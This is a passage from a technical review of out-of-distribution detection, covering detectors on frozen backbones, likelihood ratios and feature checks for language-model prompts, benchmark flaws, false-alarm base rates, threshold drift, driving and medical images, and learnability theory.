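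| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

The larger Qwen3 models were clearly better at detecting requests with no known intent. On film reviews, BERT with the simple Mahalanobis distance was slightly ahead of the largest Qwen3 model. Scale seems to help mainly when the out-of-distribution texts resemble the in-distribution ones, as it did for LLaMA. The gap between the two detectors' results closed with model size only on the film reviews, because on CLINC150 the results were already equal on the smallest Qwen3 model.

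In earlier work, BERT fine-tuned without class labels reached 82.1% on CLINC150 and 98.1% on film reviews. The frozen Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scores higher on CLINC150, the harder test, but lower on film reviews. Qwen3 is much larger and newer than BERT, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning has become unnecessary.

### Checking a prompt before generation

A language model processes the whole prompt before it writes the first word of a reply. During this stage, called prefill, it computes a feature vector for every token of the prompt. Barkley and colleagues use these vectors for a check that does not require running the language model a second time:

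1. Average the feature vectors of the prompt's tokens.
2. Compute an unfamiliarity score from the average with ReSCOPED.
3. Compare the score with a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the scores of ID texts.
4. If the score is higher, refuse the request or pass it to another system. Otherwise, let the model reply.

The global Mahalanobis distance could replace ReSCOPED in the second step with almost the same accuracy. A threshold at the 99th percentile rejects only about 1% of ordinary prompts, but since the AUROC is 90%, it probably accepts many out-of-scope ones. The bank would have to decide whether an unnecessary refusal or an answer outside the task does more harm.

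The system can also update the score as it processes the prompt, by averaging over only the tokens so far. Barkley and colleagues illustrate this with one ID and one OOD request. Both scores were unstable over the first few tokens, partly because the detector had learned from whole requests. The ID request's score then fell below the threshold, while the OOD request's score stayed above it for most of the request. Two examples are too few to show how early in a prompt a decision would be reliable.

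### The likelihood ratio

A language model also assigns a probability to any text, so the bank could flag improbable prompts, but this would also flag long prompts that are ordinary. The model computes a text's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. These probabilities are below 1, so their product shrinks as the text gets longer.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, avoid this problem by comparing two models, the pretrained original and a version fine-tuned on the ID texts. Their unfamiliarity score is

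S(x) = p_pretrained(x) / p_fine-tuned(x)

In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction. Here are two requests to the bank's assistant, with invented log-probabilities:

| Request | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Log S |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Please move two hundred dollars from my savings account to my current account" (ID) | −45 | −30 | −15 |
| "Play some jazz" (OOD) | −16 | −20 | 4 |

Both models give the request for jazz the higher probability because it is short, so a detector based on raw likelihood would rate it as more familiar. But fine-tuning made the transfer request about 3 million times more probable (e¹⁵) and the request for jazz about 55 times less probable (e⁴). The ratio measures only this change, so it ranks the two correctly.

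To see what cancels, let d(x) be the amount that fine-tuning adds to the log-probability of a text, so that

log p_fine-tuned(x) = log p_pretrained(x) + d(x)

Then log S(x) = −d(x). Anything that affects both models equally, such as length, rare words or awkward grammar, cancels out. Length can still have some influence because d(x) is a sum over tokens, so fine-tuning has more opportunities to raise the probability of a long banking request than of a short one.

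The ratio also partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection to density models of the ID data. The pretrained model stands in for the missing p(x | OOD), which assumes that OOD inputs are ordinary human language. Using raw likelihood amounts to the much stranger assumption that OOD inputs are random strings of characters.

### Where the ratio works and where it fails

Zhang and colleagues compared the ratio with raw likelihood using a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters:

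| ID texts | OOD texts | AUROC, raw likelihood | AUROC, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film reviews | 0.8% | 100% |
| Newsgroup posts | Full-length film reviews | 75.5% | 100% |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests with no known intent | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 72.1% | 99.1% |
| Text messages | Spam messages | 96.0% | 86.6% |

The 0.8% in the first row is mainly due to length, since newsgroup posts are much longer than the short reviews. The ratio separates the two corpora perfectly, but frozen RoBERTa features had already done so. On CLINC150, a harder test, the ratio scored 91.7%, the best result without class labels. An earlier method that used the labels of the 150 intents reached 98.2%.

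Spammers often misspell words in text messages on purpose to get past filters. Both models assign the misspellings low probability, so much of this useful evidence cancels out in the ratio but remains in the raw likelihood. A larger, 13-billion-parameter model did even worse, at 81.0%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained model with one fine-tuned on spam, the ratio reached 100%, but that requires knowing the kind of OOD input in advance.

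The ratio also often failed on short questions. With MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned for mathematics, its AUROC was only 21% for distinguishing general reading-comprehension questions (OOD) from competition mathematics problems (ID). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the questions' brevity, but a score based on too little information should have an AUROC close to 50%, so something must have pushed the ranking in the wrong direction.

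One remedy is to let the fine-tuned model answer first and then compute the ratio on the answer. Such a model often produces odd text outside its speciality. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them and gave "30" as its final answer. On general questions, computing the ratio on the answer alone raised the AUROC from 21% to 64% for MetaMath and from 25% to 91% for a model specialised in law.

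Another version, which scores the answer given the question, did better for the mathematics model (74%) but much worse for the legal one (39%), so an engineer would have to test the versions on each model. Scoring the answer is also slower than a check during prefill, because the model must generate the answer first.

### Deciding when to withhold an output

A model can still produce a good output from an OOD prompt. For example, a model trained to summarise articles from one newspaper may also do well on another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) therefore separates OOD detection from selective generation, in which a system withholds only the outputs it predicts will be poor.

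In one study, researchers fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles and tested it on other news and on conversations. One natural score for detecting OOD inputs is perplexity, which is high when the model assigns a low average probability to the tokens of its own output. Perplexity had an AUROC of only 42% for detecting articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, below the 50% expected by chance. The model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", so it could fail badly on articles that perplexity did not flag.

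The relative Mahalanobis distance worked much better. The researchers averaged the features of the output's tokens, then fitted one Gaussian to the BBC summaries and a background Gaussian to the model's outputs for general web pages. This raised the AUROC to 96%. The same method reached 83% with the input's features, perhaps because a poor summary looks very different from a good one even when the two articles are similar.

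Perplexity was still useful for judging quality on familiar inputs. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.26 on BBC articles but only 0.07 on one set of conversations. Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with distance by converting each to a percentile and adding them. For example, a summary at the 60th percentile of perplexity and the 90th of distance scores 150, so the system withholds it before one at the 80th and 50th, which scores 130. With all the datasets pooled, the combined score's correlation with quality was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for perplexity alone and 0.39 for distance alone. The ratings covered only 100 summaries from each of four datasets.

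A translation model in the same study shows that OOD detection can fail where selective generation does not. None of the scores detected legal texts as OOD, and the relative distance on inputs had an AUROC of 39%. Nearly half of the distinct words in these texts also occurred in the training data, which may be why they looked familiar. Yet the model translated legal texts well, and their translations were the last to be withheld under the combined score.

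### Features for known entities

All these scores treat a text as a whole, but a model's ability to answer a question may depend on a single name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked inside the Gemma 2 models for signals of whether a name was familiar. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's internal state into a small number of active features, many of which people can interpret. Some features were active for names the model recognised, and others for names it did not. The same features worked across several kinds of entity, including athletes and films.

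The researchers then changed the features to test whether they affect the model's behaviour. Strengthening an "unknown entity" feature made the chat model refuse questions about known entities. Strengthening a "known entity" feature made it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. The autoencoders had learned these features from the base model, so chat training seems to have connected refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

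In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) describe a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline a question are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. For instance, the name Michael Jordan suppresses refusal, but the invented name Michael Batkin does not. When the researchers activated the known-entity features in response to a question about Batkin, the model made up an answer.

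The default refusal resembles what the familiarity hypothesis describes in image classifiers, because it depends on familiar features being absent. Gemma's "unknown entity" features respond to unfamiliar names directly, so language models may use both kinds of signal. The interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation. However, both studies examined models from 2024, and neither measured how well the features detect OOD prompts in general.

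### Unknown facts and out-of-distribution inputs

A question about an unknown fact can be in-distribution in every other respect. Suppose customers often ask the bank's assistant about account fees, and someone asks about the fees for a "Silver Harbour account", which doesn't exist. The wording, length and topic are ordinary. Averaging the features of the whole prompt dilutes the effect of the unfamiliar name, and the likelihood ratio should be low because fine-tuning has made such questions more probable. A known-entity feature suits this case better because it responds to the name itself.

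"Who wrote Hamlet?" is the opposite case. The play is familiar to the model, which can name its author, so a known-entity feature gives no reason to refuse, but a detector for the bank's task should flag the question. Using one signal for both purposes would therefore produce both false alarms and missed detections.

A model can also recognise an entity without knowing a particular fact about it. Lindsey and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, named a famous one that he did not write. They suggest that the model recognised his name strongly enough to suppress refusal even though it could not recall one of his papers. The bank's assistant could make a similar mistake if the fee for a long-established account changed last month. A question about the fee would look ordinary and the account's name would be familiar,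 so neither a scope detector nor a known-entity feature would be likely to stop the model from giving the old fee.

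## How far do benchmark results carry over to real use?

AUROC and FPR95 describe how a detector performed on particular collections of images or texts, but an engineer needs to know how it will perform on inputs nobody has collected yet. Benchmark results can mislead because of mistakes in the test sets, because OOD inputs are usually rare in practice, and because the ID inputs change over time.

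### ID objects in OOD test sets

When Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO, they also checked the OOD test sets that researchers were already using with ImageNet-1K. They drew 400 random images from each set and looked for objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes, ignoring unclear cases. Many of the supposedly OOD images contained such objects:

| Test set | Images with an object from an ImageNet class |
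|---|---|
| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (mostly plants, animals and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImages-O (varied web photographs) | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% |

Some whole classes overlapped with ImageNet. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. Other classes were acceptable but contained individual images that were not, such as photographs of table knives that also showed a plate, which is an ImageNet class. Comparing class names cannot reveal this second kind of overlap, so Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that someone has to look at every image.

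Even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of about 57% on Places (0.95 × 59.5%). The labelling errors also penalise better networks. In a photograph of an empty desert road, a Vision Transformer confidently recognised a pole, which belongs to an ImageNet class, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole, and the evaluation counted its low confidence as correct.

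Bitterwolf and colleagues then removed the images that contained in-distribution objects and tested a Vision Transformer again. On Species, FPR95 fell by about 26 percentage points with the maximum softmax probability and 33 with the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by about 20 and 26 points, respectively. The Mahalanobis distance already had the lower FPR95 on the uncleaned data, and removing the faulty images widened its lead.

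NINCO avoids these mistakes, but its 64 classes are not a random sample of what users might submit, and no such sample is possible. Results also differ greatly between classes. The detector with the lowest average error in the study accepted 91% of cat-faced spiders, 84% of doughnuts and 73% of chicken quesadillas. Doughnuts were often confused with bagels, and quesadillas with burritos. An engineer building an app for food photographs would learn more from the food classes than from the average. ImageNet-OOD, another hand-curated test set, is broader, with 31,807 images from 637 classes according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). Testing only on natural photographs is still not enough, since many of the networks that did well on NINCO in Müller and Hein's 2024 study failed on noise images.

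### Saturation, resizing and familiar test images

Tests on small images have become too easy to show which of the best detectors is better. With frozen DINOv3 features, the global Mahalanobis distance reaches 97% to 98% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and images of house numbers. A rise from 97% to 98% would remove a third of the remaining error, but it might depend on a few mislabelled images, like the fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat.

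A good result on small images also says little about larger ones. In the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found that no method was best everywhere. The order of these three detectors on near-OOD images is completely reversed between the two tasks:

| Detector | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | AUROC, ImageNet-1K (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | 90.6% | 71.1% |
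| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0% | 76.0% |
| ASH, which discards most of a network's weaker activations | 75.3% | 78.2% |

Image processing can make a test easier still. Zhang and colleagues excluded two resized image collections because obvious artefacts made detection trivial. A detector can recognise such images by the traces of resizing, regardless of their content. Differences in sharpness may similarly have inflated the nearest-neighbour results in the PT-OOD study. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave their synthetic test images the same sizes and file formats as real ImageNet images to avoid such cues. An engineer can take a similar precaution by resizing and compressing ID and OOD images in the same way.

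With a foundation model, the test images may also resemble the pretraining data or be part of it. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21k, for example, was probably trained on many of the images in SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD. NINCO takes only one class from ImageNet-21k, but most of its images come from public websites such as iNaturalist, which a web-scale pretraining set may also cover. The evidence reviewed earlier does not settle whether such exposure helps or harms detection. Either way, the benchmark measures how well a detector rejects things that appeared in the backbone's pretraining data, which may not predict how the detector handles a product launched next year. Photographs taken after the backbone's developers collected their data would make a better test.

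### Most alarms can be false

OOD inputs are common in benchmarks but may be rare in practice. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and that a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs and 30% of OOD inputs. An FPR95 of 30% would be a good result on NINCO. The detector would produce these decisions:

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
| OOD inputs | 30 | 70 | 100 |
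| Total | 9,435 | 565 | 10,000 |

Only 70 of the 565 alarms are right, or about 12%. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, d the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and a the share of ID inputs that it flags, then

share of alarms that are right = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

If half the inputs were OOD, 93% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Its AUROC and FPR95 would be the same in both cases, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

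Even if the detector flagged all 100 OOD inputs, it would still raise 495 false alarms, so only 17% of its alarms would be right. The engineer needs a stricter limit on false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to accept 99.3% of ID inputs while still catching 70 OOD ones. FPR95 does not measure performance at that threshold.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after an alarm. The detector reduces the share of OOD inputs among accepted inputs from 1% to 0.3%, which may justify 565 quick checks by a person. It would be much less useful in a car that braked at every alarm.

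### Thresholds drift

Engineers often set the threshold at a percentile of the ID scores, which gives the intended false-alarm rate only while the distribution of those scores stays the same. If the scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of ID inputs. If a new camera then raises every ID score by 1, the detector will flag 26% of ID inputs instead of 5%. In the example above, false alarms would rise from 495 to about 2,570, and fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every OOD input.

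The scores can also fall. Blurry images might produce shorter feature vectors, which some Mahalanobis detectors treat as in-distribution. The detector would then raise fewer alarms, and the engineer might not notice that it was accepting more OOD inputs.

Counting alarms gives some warning of a change but doesn't identify its cause. If the share of OOD inputs rose from 1% to 3%, the detector in the example would raise about 695 alarms instead of 565. It would raise about the same number if the OOD share stayed at 1% and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.3%. Someone would have to inspect a sample of the alarms to find out which had happened. Recalibrating the threshold on recent inputs is the right response only if the false-alarm rate has risen. If the OOD share has risen, recalibrating would make the detector accept more OOD inputs.

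Most benchmarks take their in-distribution (ID) test images from the same source as the training images, so they don't test how detectors handle ID images that look different from the training data. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version, which adds corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and a newly collected ImageNet test set to the ID images. They report that every current approach had significant difficulty with this version.

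### Road scenes

In driving, an unfamiliar condition can matter as much as an unfamiliar object, so Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, counted both as OOD, which most benchmarks do not. They passed images from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, through frozen foundation models and fitted several density models to the features. The ID test images came from the Cityscapes validation set. The OOD images showed, among other things, real obstacles on the road, objects that a generative model had added to street scenes, and several kinds of weather.

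The table gives the FPR95 with a normalising flow, the most flexible of the density models. Grounding DINO locates objects from text descriptions. The other rows cover three models from earlier sections, with one version of each.

| Backbone | Real obstacles | Painted objects | Light synthetic fog | Dense synthetic fog | Synthetic lens flare | Real rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 16% | 2% | 36% | 0% | 5% | 35% |
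| CLIP (largest ResNet) | 37% | 43% | 67% | 21% | 47% | 22% |
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| DINOv2 (giant) | 46% | 69% | 83% | 54% | 80% | 58% |

DINOv2 did best in some earlier comparisons on ordinary photographs, but here its largest version missed more than half of the densely foggy images, perhaps because its features change too little in fog. Grounding DINO did best on most of the tests, though only with the right density model. When Keser and colleagues instead scored its features by their similarity to the average Cityscapes image, FPR95 on the painted objects rose from 2% to 82%.

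Broader pretraining helped more with objects than with weather. With a Gaussian mixture (a density built from several Gaussians), CLIP's ResNet-50 had an FPR95 of 36% on real obstacles, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On dense fog, CLIP did worse than the ImageNet network, at 47% compared with 28%. GradNorm, a score computed from the gradients of a network trained on Cityscapes, had an FPR95 of 94% on the painted objects but only 6% on dense fog, so general features do not make task-specific ones redundant.

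Keser and colleagues also tested images from Indian roads, which differ from Cityscapes in content and conditions. Several backbones, including Grounding DINO with the flow, had an FPR95 of 0%. A monitor with that threshold would reject nearly every image from India, including any that the car's perception system could handle. The density models needed no OOD examples, but choosing the threshold required a few.

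To test whether the scores predict errors, the researchers ranked the Indian images by their likelihood under the flow and measured how well a separate network divided them into road, cars and other regions. They calculated the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a share of their combined area, averaged over the classes. This rose from 43.6% on all the images to 46.9% on the half most similar to Cityscapes and 49.4% on the most similar quarter. The scores therefore help somewhat in predicting errors, but a gain of about 6 points is small for discarding three-quarters of the images.

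### New scanners, patients and lesions

Medical images show more clearly where general pretraining falls short. Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, used a small Vision Transformer pretrained on labelled, non-medical images and kept it frozen. Their method works in three steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses a feature vector z to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it as ẑ, on the ID features.
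2. For a new image, compute the reconstruction error r = z − ẑ.
3. Score the image by rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r, where Σ is the covariance of these errors on ID data.

The third step is to compute the Mahalanobis distance of the errors, which, unlike the length of r, does not treat all directions alike. If the threshold is set at, say, the 95th percentile of the ID scores, the method needs no class labels or OOD images.

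Di Salvo and colleagues tested it on three kinds of image. For tissue slides, the ID data were small pictures of dividing and non-dividing cells, and the OOD data came from other scanners, from other cancers and species, or from unrelated medical tests. For chest X-rays, adults were ID and children OOD. For photographs of skin lesions, the ID data were lesions that do not arise from pigment cells, and the OOD data were lesions that do. The AUROCs were:

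| OOD images | Maximum softmax probability | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis++ | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from other scanners | 46.7% | 90.9% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| Other cancers and species | 48.9% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 83.4% |
| Unrelated medical tests | 62.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Children's chest X-rays | 71.6% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 94.0% |
| Pigment-cell skin lesions | 49.0% | 57.4% | 57.2% | 59.2% |

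A backbone with no medicine-specific training still detected images from new scanners and younger patients fairly well, as long as the detector used distances or reconstruction errors instead of softmax confidence. The choice among those detectors mattered much less, with MaRS leading Mahalanobis++ by only 0.7 points on average. Di Salvo and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but they counted three runs on each of five datasets, and Mahalanobis++ gives the same result in every run.

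Every method performed close to chance on skin lesions. The backbone may not represent the difference between the two kinds of lesion, or the detector may give too little weight to the features that do. The training set was also small, with only 1,535 ID images of a varied group of lesions. Training a linear classifier on both kinds of lesion, like the "oracle" in Li and colleagues' experiments, would show whether the backbone's features can be used to tell them apart. Di Salvo and colleagues suggest trying backbones pretrained on medical images.

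The contrast between scanners and lesions fits a wider pattern described in the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Methods based on the Mahalanobis distance tend to detect changes in an image's context well and changes in its meaning poorly. A new scanner can alter the whole image, while a new disease may alter only a small part of it. Using synthetic artefacts in medical images, Anthony and Kamnitsas found in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) that the best layer for computing the distance depends on the type of artefact. A hospital that tunes a detector on one type of artefact could therefore choose the wrong layer for another.

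### What learnability theory rules out

No set of tests can cover every possible OOD input, so a mathematical guarantee would be useful. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) used probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study whether one is possible. Roughly, a problem is PAC learnable if some algorithm, given enough training data, gets as close as one likes to the lowest possible error, whichever of the allowed distributions the data come from. In OOD detection, the training data contain only ID inputs, but the error also includes mistakes on OOD inputs.

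Without assumptions about the OOD inputs, no detector can be guaranteed to work. Any useful detector has to accept some images that differ from its training images, or it would reject every new photograph of a known class, such as turtles. If it wrongly accepts even a small group of OOD images, all the OOD inputs it receives in practice might come from that group, and it would miss every one. The training data cannot rule this out, because they contain no OOD inputs.

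A longer paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), uses a condition that must hold if detection is learnable:

lowest overall error = (1 − π) × lowest ID error + π × lowest OOD error

where π is again the share of inputs that are OOD. The two errors on the right may come from different detectors, so the condition requires a single detector that is as good as possible on both kinds of input at once.

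The condition fails when ID and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose each input is a single number, and half the inputs are ID, spread evenly between 0 and 2, while the other half are OOD, spread evenly between 1 and 3. A detector that accepts everything makes no ID errors, and one that rejects everything makes no OOD errors, so the right-hand side is zero. But half of all inputs lie between 1 and 2, where ID and OOD are equally common, and any detector gets half of those wrong, so the lowest overall error is 25%.

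Detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, but Fang, Li and colleagues also give conditions under which it is learnable, and argue that some of the obstacles may not arise in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive results by relaxing the definition of learnability. They let the amount of training data needed depend on the case (non-uniform learnability), instead of requiring one amount to be enough in every allowed case (uniform learnability). Several problems that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the non-uniform one. This helps explain why detectors often work, but an engineer who doesn't know which case applies also doesn't know how much data is enough.

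The theorem still applies after broad pretraining, because its argument holds for feature vectors as well as images. A detector on a frozen backbone still has to accept some region of feature space, and OOD inputs may fall inside it. Such inputs exist even for a very large CLIP model. Adaloglou and colleagues altered an image of a deer, and the model's features for it resembled those of an apple.

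Pretraining adds the assumption that future OOD inputs are likely to differ from the task's data in ways the backbone learned to represent. This is reasonable for distinguishing automobiles from pickup trucks, since web images and captions contain many examples of the difference. It is much riskier for distinguishing two kinds of skin lesion or detecting light fog. An engineer can check the assumption on examples of the OOD inputs that seem most likely or most dangerous, but it remains untested for other kinds of input.
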